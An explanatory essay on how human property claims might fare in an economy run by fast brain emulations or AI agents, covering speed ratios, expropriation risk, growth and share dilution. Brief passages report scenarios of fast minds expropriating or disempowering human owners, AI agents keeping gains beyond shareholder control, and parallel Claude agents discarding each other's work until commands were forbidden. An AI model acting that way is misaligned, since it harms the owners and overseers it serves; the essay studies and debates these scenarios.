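# Fast AI economies and slow human property owners

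## Minds of different speeds under one system of property

A computer program that thinks like a person could think much faster than one. If many such programs worked, traded, sued and voted alongside humans under one system of property, they might go through a thousand years of business and politics in one year of a human landlord's life. The problem of slow owners is whether the landlord would still legally own the property at the end of that year.

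The economist Robin Hanson has given the most detailed picture of such an economy, in which the fast minds are software copies of human brains. More recent writers mostly assume AI agents instead. The property question is much the same in both cases, but copied brains are easier to reason about because they would start out with human motives and memories.

### Emulations and their speeds

An emulation, or em, is a software copy of a particular human brain. It would be made by scanning the brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then running a model of them on a computer. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, assumes that a good enough model would think and act as the original person would, and so could do her job. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Hanson guessed that it might take about a century and would first require cheap computers, fine scans and accurate models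 of brain cells. Whether an em would be conscious is a separate dispute, which property law can probably leave open, since a company can own a building without being thought conscious.

Cell chemistry keeps a living brain from running much faster, but an em can be sped up with more hardware, because a brain does many things at once and a model of it can be divided among processors working in parallel. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, over a range from about a million times slower than a human to about a million times faster. Until physical limits interfere, doubling an em's speed therefore roughly doubles its cost per calendar hour but leaves its cost per thought about the same.

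The speed-up factor, written k, is the number of years a fast mind experiences in one calendar year. Hanson calls an em with k = 1,000 a kilo-em, and one that runs at a thousandth of human speed a milli-em. An AI agent has no human original to compare it with, so its k is defined more loosely, as the number of years a capable person would need to do the thinking and dealing that the agent does in one calendar year.

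### Calendar time and subjective time

Calendar time is the time that clocks measure and humans live by. Subjective time is the time the fast mind experiences, which equals calendar time multiplied by k. A calendar year has 8,760 hours, so at k = 1,000 a subjective year takes 8.76 calendar hours.

| Calendar time | Subjective time at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | about 6 weeks |
| 8.76 hours | 1 year |
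| 1 day | 2.7 years |
| 1 week | 19 years |
| 30 days | 82 years |
| 1 year | 1,000 years |

For a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human's, a human who sleeps for eight hours is out of touch for about eleven months. Thirty days' notice, an ordinary term in human contracts, lasts about 82 years for that mind.

Slow owners need not be human, because an em can also choose to run slowly. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Hanson, Scott Alexander imagines an em that costs $100 a year to run at human speed and retires with $10 in savings. It slows itself to a thousandth of human speed, which cuts its hardware rent to ten cents a year, and a bond paying 1% on the $10 covers the rent indefinitely. The retiree now experiences about one week every twenty calendar years. Alexander jokes that it will die after a couple of its own minutes because somebody in the fast world will have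 started a war and bombed the data centre. The example fairly illustrates the general problem. The em depends on a bond to survive, and a million years pass in a kilo-em's world during each year the em experiences.

### Hanson's scenario

Hanson supposed that emulations are cheap and then applied ordinary economics and other standard science to the result. The most important factor is copying. A firm that needs a thousand programmers can copy one excellent programmer a thousand times, so the supply of labour grows as fast as anyone can build computers. Wages fall until they barely cover the cost of an emulation's hardware. Humans can't live on that, so they stop earning wages.

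With labour no longer scarce, the economy can grow much faster. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that it might double roughly every month, compared with about every fifteen years now. He estimates this in two ways, from the time a factory needs to produce its own mass in machinery and from how much growth sped up when foragers took up farming and farmers took up industry. Both estimates are rough, and other economists dispute them. He thinks the speed at which ems think adds rather little to growth, and that most of it comes from factories that can produce workers as quickly as they produce everything else.

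In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson puts the typical em at 1,000 times human speed, though speeds vary widely. Managers and programmers run fast, and rulers can run faster than the people they rule. The ems who would manage a human's shares, or rewrite the laws governing those shares, are therefore likely to be among the faster ones.

Humans in this scenario all retire at about the same time and live on investments. They start the era owning almost everything, since the em economy grows out of theirs, and they keep real estate, stocks, bonds and patents. Hanson expects their total wealth to rise fast while their share of all wealth falls. He compares them to today's pensioners, whom he says "we rarely kill or steal from".

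Hanson expects the em era to last a year or two by the calendar, a figure he also infers from the pattern of earlier eras. At typical em speed, that is one or two thousand subjective years. Then, he told MIT IDE, "something else may happen, I know not what". A review by Bayesian Investor, *The Age of Em* (2016), notes that the book does not cover the stranger eras that might follow. Hanson's account of a comfortable human retirement therefore covers only its first year or two. Someone who is forty when it begins may have another half-century to provide for after his forecast ends.

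Hanson also assumed that when ems arrived, other kinds of artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human ability, so em labour would remain the best available for a long stretch of subjective time. This assumption has aged worse than the rest. If AI agents come first, much of the scenario's economics could still apply, since agents are also easy to copy, but the parts that depend on the fast population being human in character would be harder to defend.

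### What a property claim depends on

A claim, meaning any legal right to an asset or its income, lasts only as long as the people and institutions that honour it. Owning a field depends largely on what other people do. A registrar keeps the record and neighbours stay off the land, and if they don't, a judge orders them out and the police enforce the order. Owning a share depends on other people even more, because it requires directors who pay the dividend and a court that will make them pay it.

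What those institutions allow people to own also changes. Guive Assadi notes in *The case for AI property rights* that property differed between the Roman Republic, Song China and eighteenth-century Britain. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he adds that people once owned slaves alongside the kinds of things they own now, and that nobody owns slaves today. Abolition was right, and it also shows that a whole class of property claims can disappear while the rest of the system continues.

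Two terms describe how quickly claims fail. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that a claim still in existence will fail. The half-life is the time in which half of a group of claims fails. Suppose that 1,000 claims face a hazard rate of 1% a year. Ten fail in the first year and leave 990; about ten more fail in the second. After 69 years roughly 500 remain, so the half-life is 69 years. (For small hazard rates, dividing 0.69 by h gives the half-life closely enough.)

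The owner's risk depends on whether the 1% applies per calendar year or per subjective year of the minds who run the registry and the court. With calendar years, a human owner in a fast economy is no worse off than before. But if the rate applies per subjective year, those 69 years pass in 25 calendar days at k = 1,000.

### The argument that claims will lapse

Bryan Caplan, a colleague and critic of Hanson's, argued in a 2016 review for Econlib that even a small risk of expropriation in each generation of ems would add up quickly for humans. If each generation has only a 0.5% chance of taking human property without full compensation, and ems live through millennia in one human year, the chance per human year is about 40%. That figure requires about a hundred generations per human year. At exactly 1,000 subjective years per human year and 25 years per generation, there would be forty generations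 and an 18% chance, which is still too high for people to rely on their property for retirement.

Caplan's sum takes several things for granted. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Fast minds will run the institutions that honour property: the courts, registries, banks, firms and legislatures. "How fast a machine economy could run" tests this, since not everything in an economy speeds up when its managers think faster.
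2. Those institutions will change in subjective time, at the pace of the lives inside them. "How long endowments, trusts and religious houses have lasted" and "How long private owners have kept land, shares and bonds" collect the human record from which any estimate has to start. "Calculating the chance that a claim survives" asks how much of the historical risk would really speed up.
3. Slow owners can notice a threat and respond to it only in calendar time. The sections on supervising managers, on legal deadlines and on votes and constitutions each test this in one setting, and "Trustees, delays and other protections for slow owners" asks whether owners could arrange a way round it.
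4. So human claims will probably lapse within a short stretch of calendar time. "Why fast agents might respect the property of slow ones" looks for reasons to resist this conclusion even if everything above it is true. "What fast growth does to a passive owner's wealth and share" takes up the owner whose claim survives and still dwindles as a part of the whole.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that institutions change in subjective time, which is far from obvious. By Hanson's numbers, if the economy doubles monthly, a kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster than a human, waits 82 subjective years for each doubling, so growth would feel slower to it than ours feels to us. A calendar year would contain twelve doublings, which would take 180 years at today's rate. If property rules change mainly because the economy changes shape, the human owner faces something like 180 years' worth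 of upheaval in a year. If they change because each generation forgets what the last one promised, the figure is closer to 1,000. Some dangers, such as earthquakes, occur at the same rate per calendar year however fast anyone thinks.

Ems could lose their ties to humans early. Hanson gives an em a useful career of perhaps a subjective century, after which it retires to a slower speed. At k = 1,000, a century takes about five weeks. The first ems remember being human and have human friends, but by the second month most working ems might have no such ties. In a shorter Econlib piece (2016), Caplan says that the risk of conflict would rise over time as ems develop an identity and a social network of their own. He expects people to select ems for docility and regards the whole scenario as astronomically unlikely, but he argues that Hanson's premises, taken seriously, lead to a much darker outcome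 than Hanson concludes.

### The main positions

Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees. He argued that ems who depend on the same legal and financial systems as humans may be reluctant to wreck them. Caplan responded, again at Econlib (2016), that by his calculation humans would probably be wiped out one year into the em era, and asked Hanson where the calculation went wrong.

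Alexander doubts that slow retirees would last long beside fast, armed neighbours. He also fears that the economy could end up as companies trading with each other, with no people left for it to serve.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge argues that human owners would lose their share of the economy and their control over it even if peace and the rule of law held, much as landed aristocrats did during the Industrial Revolution. He allows that this could take decades or even centuries, so his argument doesn't depend on minds that run a thousand times faster than ours.

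Assadi is more hopeful. He thinks AIs that own property would leave human owners alone, even idle ones, because an AI that helped to expropriate the useless would have to wonder whether the same would happen to it once it became obsolete.

The law professor Peter Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein (2026) propose that the law should let AIs make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims (suits for wrongful harm), so that humans and AIs gain more from repeated small trades than from trying to destroy each other. Assadi points out that their proposal assumes AIs will still want to hire humans, whereas his is meant to work when humans have nothing to offer except their ownership of property.

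## How fast a machine economy could run

A fast economy would have at least four speeds, though the argument that human claims will soon lapse uses a single speed, k, for the whole economy. The four are: how fast one mind thinks, how much work many copies running in parallel do per calendar day, how quickly factories, mines and power stations can make more of themselves, and how quickly laws, courts and habits of ownership change. Only the speed of institutional change directly determines how long a title to land survives. It is also the hardest to estimate, and the other three matter to an owner mainly because they might drive it.

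### Parallel copies and successive decisions

A million ems at human speed do a million years of work in a calendar year. They can process a million separate land registry applications at once, which clears the backlog but leaves property law unchanged. The steps in a dispute over one field, however, must happen in order: the claimant files, the neighbour answers, a judge rules, the loser appeals, and perhaps a legislature amends the statute in response to the appeal court's decision. If the dispute has twenty such steps and each takes a week of thought, it lasts twenty weeks whether each side has one lawyer or a million. Minds running at 1,000 times human speed (k = 1,000) would finish it in under three and a half hours.

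Copies can avoid some of this delay by preparing for every outcome in advance. Twenty yes-or-no decisions have about a million possible sequences, so a million copies could each prepare a response to one of them. But rulings, bids and amendments usually have more than two possible outcomes. With a hundred possible outcomes for each decision, a million copies can cover only three decisions in a row.

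Over a century, people make many decisions while living with the results of earlier ones. A million AI copies running in parallel reproduce that only if their decisions depend on one another in the same way. The longest chain of dependent decisions in a year therefore matters more to an owner than the total amount of thinking.

Computer engineers describe a related limit with Amdahl's law. If a share p of a job speeds up by a factor s and the rest doesn't speed up at all, the whole job speeds up by 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). Take a house sale that lasts thirty days, of which 29 go on reading, bargaining and drafting and one on a surveyor's visit. At s = 1,000 the 29 days shrink to about 42 minutes, but the surveyor still needs a day, so the sale goes only about 29 times faster. (Human review of code already holds up software work at the AI company Anthropic in this way, according to The Decoder's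 *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.)

### What speed costs, and who would pay for it

Hanson's rule that cost rises in proportion to speed does not hold at very low or very high speeds. In *Fast Em Bosses*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that above perhaps a million times human speed, each extra 1% of speed adds more than 1% to the cost, and that this added cost grows without limit as the em nears the fastest speed that hardware allows, perhaps a billion times human speed.

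Memory costs limit how much an em can save by slowing down, because it has to store the contents of its brain however slowly it runs, as Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*. An em running at k times human speed costs M + Ck per calendar hour, where M is the cost of memory and C is the cost of computing at human speed. While Ck is much larger than M, slowing down tenfold cuts the total cost by almost 90%. At k = M/C the two costs are equal, and another tenfold slowdown saves only 45%. Hanson expects the slowest ems to run at about that point. From current prices, he estimated this speed at between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. An em running at that middle speed since the universe began would have experienced little more than a year. The thrifty retiree who runs at a thousandth of human speed is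 therefore still far above the limit, and some em owners could be far slower than any human.

Hanson expects the typical em to run at about a thousand times human speed, even though a thought costs the same at any speed up to a million times. His reasons are mostly about who has to work with whom. Faster minds notice signal delays over shorter distances, so they have to crowd together. Ems who often talk to each other want to run at the same speed, so speeds clump, and in his book Hanson guesses that neighbouring clumps would differ by a factor of about eight. An em that controls a machine needs reactions about as quick as the machine's own movements. Human reactions take a fraction of a second, about as long as a limb takes to swing back and forth, and a faster brain would help a little but use too many resources.

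In other jobs, speed is useful in itself. Firms would speed up a project that is racing against a rival's, or one that would otherwise take a large part of the economy's doubling time. Each side in an important negotiation gains by out-thinking the other. When tasks have to fit together closely, one very fast em can do them all, such as writing an entire large program or filling the top thousand management posts in a firm. Hanson also expects ems to run fast during sleep and leisure so that they spend less time away from work.

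Ems who often talk to humans would run near human speed. A human landlord might therefore deal with a clerk who seems to work at an ordinary pace, even if the clerk's managers run far faster.

### Distance, machinery and waiting

Light travels 15 kilometres and back in a ten-thousandth of a second. To a kilo-em, an emulated mind running at 1,000 times human speed, that feels like a tenth of a second, roughly a human reaction time, so Hanson gives 15 kilometres as the greatest distance at which kilo-ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality. A signal in glass fibre needs about 60 milliseconds to cross the Atlantic and return, which feels like a minute to a kilo-em and nearly 17 hours to a mind running at a million times human speed.

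At k = 1,000, communication delay does very little to slow law or finance. A kilo-em in London would get its answer from New York in what felt like a minute, plus the time the other side spent thinking. That delay would spoil a conversation, but people ran empires by letters that took weeks or months to arrive.

Moving and building things would seem slow to minds running this fast. Alexander calculates in Slate Star Codex that an hour's hypersonic flight from New York to Los Angeles would feel like forty days to a kilo-em. Construction takes longer still. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series on how quickly a fully automated economy could grow, Damon Binder (2026) cites Tesla's Shanghai car plant, built in 168 days, as an example of current best practice. At k = 1,000, that is about 460 subjective years. Robot crews working day and night could probably build faster, but Binder notes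 that they would still have to wait for concrete to set, furnace linings to cure, chip factories to bring down their defect rates, and living things to grow.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's observation that even an AI able to improve itself could not quickly find out what a drug does over decades of use, or hold elections sooner than a constitution allows. Changing the law would not make the drug's long-term effects appear any sooner. Legal waiting times, however, slow a fast society only as long as its members choose to keep them, since anyone with the power to amend a constitution can bring forward an election.

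### How quickly factories could double

Hanson bases his forecast of a monthly doubling partly on factories. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he says today's machine shops and factories need roughly one to three months to make machines equal in quantity, quality, variety and value to their own. He adds that decades ago engineers sketched designs for systems that might copy themselves almost completely in six to twelve months.

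His other evidence is the historical trend. *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, gives a doubling time for output of about 900 years for most of the farming era and about 15 years after the Industrial Revolution, a sixtyfold change. Another sixtyfold change would cut the doubling time to three months, while a monthly doubling would require a 180-fold change. There have been too few transitions to tell which is more likely, or whether there will be another jump at all.

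The factory evidence is easier to test. A machine shop doesn't make its own steel, electricity or buildings, so we can't infer much from its speed about how fast an economy that has to supply all of them could run. Binder took US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, added the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, and replaced human workers with robots and computers. He then calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together. The table shows how the doubling time changes as he adds one complication after another.

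| Included in the calculation | Factories staffed day and night | Every machine running every hour |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in building and installing | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output consumed, not reinvested | 26 months | 15 months |

In a later part, Binder calculates how soon the capital in each industry could pay for its own replacement, counting everything its suppliers use. Machine shops need 19 days and makers of machine tools need 29. Hanson's figure of one to three months is therefore reasonable, even cautious, for machinery. But the same calculation gives a minimum doubling time of about seven months for the whole economy. Energy is the biggest constraint, though even if it were free, the minimum would be five or six months. If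 present-day solar panels replaced fossil fuels, the minimum would rise to about 17 months.

Delays also limit the gains from better machines. Binder shows this with a model of a one-industry economy, in which each unit of capital makes *a* units of new capital per year, and each new unit starts work after a delay of *L* years. The growth rate *g* then satisfies *g* = *a*·e^(−*gL*). If capital reproduces its own value every month (*a* = 12), the economy doubles every three weeks with no delay. A three-month delay increases the doubling time to two months, and making the machines twice as productive only reduces it to about six weeks.

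Binder thinks techniques that industry already uses or once used could shorten the doubling time to four to eight months. Firms would stop building offices, make cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to some production methods from as early as 1947 that used more labour and less equipment. Much faster growth would require new technology. He describes thin solar panels, designed to last one year instead of twenty-five, that might let the energy supply double in ten days to a month. He doubts that mining and smelting would then slow growth much, but robots and computer chips might, because their supply chains are longer.

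Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, also estimates that a robot workforce would at first take about a year to double. It suggests that the eventual limit is a doubling time of days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These examples show that physics allows organisms with brains to multiply that fast, but they are weak evidence about an economy that also has to make complex products such as jet engines.

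A doubling time of about a year is the best-supported figure for the start of a fully automated economy. The economy may later reach Hanson's doubling time of a month, but that depends on equipment nobody has yet built at scale. Both figures assume full automation, which is a long way off in physical work. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Humanoid production is doubling every six months from a tiny base, while production of robotic arms, at 570,000 a year, doubles about every eight years.

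### Measured speeds of AI systems in 2026

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words averaging about three quarters of an English word. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives a speed of 78.1 tokens per second for a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in August 2026. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) timed thirty combinations of model and provider. It measured 78 tokens per second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 92 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The fastest combination, the open model Qwen 3 on specialised chips from Cerebras, reached 525.

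At 78 tokens per second, a model writes about 3,500 words a minute. If an adult reads roughly 250 words a minute and types roughly 40, the model writes about 14 times as fast as the adult reads and nearly 90 times as fast as the adult types. On the Cerebras chips, the ratios are about 90 and 600.

Output speed is the closest available measure of how fast one AI mind thinks serially, but it is a rough one. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* counts tokens per second only after text starts to arrive, which leaves out the wait beforehand. Output speed also leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for programs to run and other people to reply.

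Large software projects mostly measure how much AIs can produce by working in parallel. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once and translated the 535,496 lines in 11 days, at a cost of roughly $165,000 according to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, thinks a small team of engineers would have needed a full year. If he is right, the copies of Claude together finished about 33 times faster than the team would have.

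Most of that came from the number of agents. If the small team had four engineers, the agents did four engineer-years of work in 704 agent-days, or just under two agent-years. Each agent therefore did only about twice as much as an engineer in the same time, while working nights and weekends. A company that ran 30,000 agents at once would produce far more in parallel than Sumner did, but each agent would think no faster.

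The project's record also shows which work could be divided. The agents added more than 750,000 lines in the first nine hours, when each could translate its own file without waiting for the others, but none of that code worked yet. They spent much of the next ten days getting the pieces to compile, run together and pass Bun's tests. Early on, some agents ran commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work, and Sumner had to forbid those commands. This was an easy case for coordination because the old program and a test suite with a million checks defined the right answer in advance, and a legislature deciding who should own land has nothing comparable.

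Another measurement is how long a task a model can complete when each step depends on earlier ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, an organisation that tests this, put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That is how long a skilled person would need, and the model may take more or less time.

For an em, subjective time has a fairly clear meaning, since the em thinks as its human original did and remembers yesterday. For a language model, it is hard to say how to measure it. Tokens don't work as a measure, because models need different numbers of them for the same work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 got the same score on its tests, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 78,000. If a token were a moment of experience, Fable would have lived nearly three times as long to do the same work. Memory is also a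 difficulty, because the copies of Claude that translated Bun worked from separate contexts and shared written guides. It's unclear whether together they lived through 11 days, two years, or neither. Generations of agents are even harder to count, and Caplan's calculation depends on counting generations. It is safer to compare the amount of dependent business that agents complete in a calendar year with the amount people would have completed.

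### A range for each activity

The value of k differs among the things a property owner depends on. The ranges below are rough judgements based on the evidence above, and they assume an economy in which ems or AI agents do nearly all the work.

| Activity | Plausible k | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 10 to 1,000 | Present language models at the low end, Hanson's typical em at the high end |
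| Trade in shares, bonds and data | 10 to 1,000 | About the speed of thinking, since messages cross the world in a fraction of a second |
| Trade in land and goods | 10 to 200 | Inspection, transport and building |
| Lawmaking | 1 to 200 | Fixed election dates at the low end, a monthly economic doubling at the high end |

The value of k for thinking could be well above 1,000 if Hanson is right about costs, and k for shares and bonds would probably rise with it. Lawmaking is the least certain. Its k could stay close to 1 if constitutions keep their present timetables and fast minds obey them. If law changes because the economy does, k would be about 15 for an economy that doubles every year and 180 for one that doubles every month. For k to reach 1,000 or more, fast minds would have to stop tying their politics to the calendar altogether and revise property law once per subjective generation,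 even when the physical economy has changed little. That could happen, but it needs a separate argument.

Caplan's estimate depends heavily on the choice of k. With his risk per generation and 25-year generations, a lawmaking k of 180 gives a yearly risk of about 3.5% instead of his 40%, and a k of 15 gives about 0.3%. Neither figure allows for the part of the risk that doesn't speed up at all.

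## What fast growth does to a passive owner's wealth and share

Fast growth could make slow owners extremely rich, because they would spend at a human pace while their investments grew at the pace of the machine economy. Suppose the economy doubles every month, as Hanson forecasts, and an owner with $100,000 earns the average return, so her wealth grows as fast as the economy. After a year, or twelve doublings, she has 4,096 times what she started with, or about $410 million.

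Her living costs barely reduce this. If she withdraws $4,000 at the end of every month, she finishes the year with $393 million, about 4% less. At a return of 100% a month, $4,000 earns another $4,000 every month, so that sum covers her spending indefinitely while the other $96,000 grows. People who start with less than a month's spending eventually run out of money. Someone with $3,000 who spends $4,000 a month has $2,000 left after one month and nothing after two. Trammell and Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

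The better-supported figure for early automation is an economy that doubles once a year. At that rate, the same increase takes twelve years, and the owner needs a year's spending in hand instead of a month's.

Slowness also helps an owner keep up with other owners. If the others spend part of their returns, the economy grows more slowly than untouched investments do, so an owner who spends almost nothing gains on them. Trammell and Patel conclude that a fully automated economy would end up belonging to the people who start richest, save the most and take about the amount of risk that maximises long-run growth. Humans would start richest in Hanson's scenario. They would also be hard to beat at saving, since a mind at k = 1,000 has to pay for a thousand years of living each calendar year. They might do worse on risk, because retired people usually invest cautiously.

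### Land, energy and human services

Fast growth can produce many more cars and computers but not much more land. Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to owners of natural resources at about 5%. If that share holds while total income grows 4,096-fold, and the acreage stays the same, the average rent on an acre rises by up to 4,096-fold. For land and other things in fixed supply, an owner's share of the economy therefore matters more than her wealth. If her wealth has kept pace with the economy, she can rent as much land as before. If it has risen only 1,200-fold, she can rent 28% as much, although she can buy far more manufactured goods.

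Rents would rise unevenly. Trammell and Patel expect the very rich to bid up the most beautiful beaches and ignore ordinary houses around Kansas City. Pasture in Montana might become valuable if solar panels and robot factories spread that far. The price of a median American house now buys more than 400 acres of it. They think nearly all income would then go to the owners of natural resources, though this may be a long way off.

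Energy supply can grow, but Binder found it to be the biggest constraint on doubling, so households would bid against factories for electricity. The supply of human services would be closer to fixed, like land, because the number of humans wouldn't double every month. A nurse who owns shares would no longer need her job, and the pay needed to bring her back would rise as she got richer. In Slate Star Codex, Alexander imagines humans paying as much for a cheeseburger as it would cost to keep thousands of ems in luxury for their whole lives.

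### Why owners might earn less than the average return

Millidge argues that human owners would lose ground even under the rule of law, first because of the kind of capital they own. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital was mostly farmland. Factories and railways then earned much higher returns, and their owners could expand them far more easily than a landowner could expand an estate. Millidge expects AI systems, computing power and other kinds of capital that nobody can yet predict to outgrow today's assets in the same way.

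Many people own assets that are poorly suited to fast AI growth. Trammell and Patel note that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. New technology can also hurt the companies people own shares in. Kogan, Li and Papanikolaou (2025) found that when major innovators develop technologies similar to a company's own, the company's profit growth tends to fall over the next seven years, especially if it innovates little itself.

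An owner who can't tell which assets will win could try to hold some of everything. Index funds do this cheaply for large listed companies by holding shares in every company on a published list. Millidge objects that in an economic revolution most growth comes from new firms, which aren't on the list yet. Many new firms also need little outside money. A factory owner could start with a small loan and build the next factory from the profits of the first, so outsiders had little chance to buy in.

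*Drifting apart* (Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues, 2015) measured this effect in the United States. Dividends per share on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, grew about 2% a year more slowly than total dividends, largely because new companies kept entering the index. An investor who wants to keep holding the whole market has to buy shares in the new companies. If she spends her dividends, she has to sell some of her old shares to buy the new ones, and her fraction of the market shrinks. At 2% a year, she would lose about 26% of that fraction in the fifteen years that the world economy now takes to double. A slow owner in a fast economy would reinvest nearly all her dividends and so lose less.

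Millidge thinks some value would go to newcomers even if humans owned all the capital at the start. To prevent this, the owners would have to charge every user of their capital exactly what it was worth to that user. Landlords came close to this with tenant farmers, because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield. They couldn't do it with factories, because the industrialist knew better than the landlord how much a site would earn. AI agents trading on their own account would likewise know more about their businesses than human investors did. They could keep part of the gain, reinvest it and build up their own capital.

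Shareholders' weak control over managers makes this harder to stop. Shareholders spread their attention over many companies, while managers concentrate on one and know it far better. Shareholders can usually prevent the worst abuses, but they seldom run the companies themselves, and they would have even less influence over managers who think much faster than they do.

### The leak over twelve doublings

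Let λ be the fraction of their share that owners lose each time the economy doubles. After *n* doublings they hold (1 − λ)^*n* of their original share, and their wealth has grown by a factor of (2(1 − λ))^*n*. λ is half the fraction of growth that goes to newcomers. If the economy grows from 1 to 2 and newcomers take half of the increase, the original owners have 1.5 out of 2, or 75% of the total, so λ is 25%.

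| Growth that goes to newcomers | Share lost per doubling | Share left after 12 doublings | Growth in owners' wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 4,096-fold |
| 2% | 1% | 89% | about 3,600-fold |
| 20% | 10% | 28% | about 1,200-fold |
| 50% | 25% | 3% | about 130-fold |
| All | 50% | 0.02% | none |

Millidge guesses that owners of existing capital have probably received less than half of the value created during the Industrial Revolution and today. If so, they lose more than 25% of their share with each doubling, close to the figure for an American investor who spends her dividends. He gives no data, and the American figure overstates the loss for someone who reinvests. A loss of 10% to 25% per doubling seems reasonable for a diversified owner, but that range is based on an economy where people start the companies and growth is slow.

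Even if owners lost 25% of their share of the economy's wealth with each doubling, they would be 130 times richer after twelve doublings. But if rents had kept pace with the economy, they could afford only about 3% as much land as at the start.

The number of doublings is limited. The Sun gives off roughly twenty trillion times as much power as people now use, which allows about 44 doublings of energy use. After 44 doublings, a 1% leak would leave owners with 64% of their original share and a 10% leak with about 1%. (Output could continue to grow after that if the economy found better uses for the same energy.)

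### Why speed makes the leak worse

If an owner loses the same fraction of their share each time the economy doubles, faster growth only makes the loss happen sooner. An owner who loses 10% of their remaining share per doubling is down to half after 6.6 doublings, which take about a century at today's pace and under seven months in Hanson's economy.

The loss per doubling would increase if the delays before outsiders can invest stayed fixed in calendar time. Many indexes add new companies at quarterly reviews. The world economy now grows by about 1% between reviews, so a start-up growing twice as fast becomes only about 2% more expensive while an index fund waits to buy it. If the economy doubled monthly, it would double three times between reviews, and a start-up doubling twice as often would become 64 times as expensive. Its founders and private backers would keep all of that gain.

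The rules on new listings are easy to change, however, and some index providers shortened their waits in 2026. According to Invesco's *Major US equity indexes IPO treatments* (2026), large enough new companies can now enter the Russell 1000 after about 5 trading days and the Nasdaq-100 after about 15. The S&P 500 still requires twelve months of trading, as well as recent profits. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow 4,096-fold before a newly listed company could join the S&P 500.

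The rocket company SpaceX is an example of the shorter waits. It listed on 12 June and joined the Nasdaq-100 on 7 July, according to MoneySense's *When will Anthropic be added to index ETFs?* (2026), and by 10 November it made up 2.9% of that index. Anthropic listed on 19 November. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* gave 11 and 21 December as its likely entry dates for the Russell 1000 and the Nasdaq-100, so index investors would wait about a month. It also cites an estimate that index funds might have to buy more than $19 billion of the shares in the first month. Because the funds buy on predictable dates, other traders can buy first and sell to them at a higher price.

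Shorter waits after listing don't help passive owners share in growth that happens before it. Anthropic was worth around $20 billion in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the share sale valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its value therefore rose 75-fold, or more than six doublings, before ordinary investors could buy shares directly. Part of the increase was new money from investors, so the early backers' shares rose by less than 75-fold. Index investors also had some indirect exposure, because large listed companies own stakes in private AI firms. Anthropic is also an extreme success, and people who invest in start-ups lose money on the many that fail.

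The broader trend is stronger evidence for Millidge's view than any single company is. Trammell and Patel report that private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. They attribute the rise mainly to know-how and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. They expect it to continue, although AI might reverse it by making private companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool. Even a fund run by software that revised its holdings every minute couldn't buy shares that the founders didn't want to sell.

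### Economic models of ownership after full automation

Trammell and Patel assume that machines eventually become a full substitute for human workers, so nearly all income goes to owners of capital. They think inequality would then keep rising, because the rich save more and can get into better investments. If everyone instead faced the same taxes, had no bad luck, saved the same fraction and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a very high level.

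This seems to contradict Millidge, who expects today's owners to lose out to newcomers. The two views differ largely because Millidge assumes that some AI agents would keep what they earned. Trammell and Patel expect new fortunes to stop displacing old ones once the entrepreneurs are AI systems that people own and bequeath. In both accounts, a person with modest savings in an index fund falls behind either much richer humans or AIs.

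Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complains that Trammell and Patel's scenario mixes together many separate issues, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and how much returns differ between investors. Differences in returns matter most for passive owners, and economists often assume them in their models. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), for example, generates concentrated wealth from random differences in growth between fortunes. Because the model assumes unequal returns, it shows their effects but isn't evidence that they would occur.

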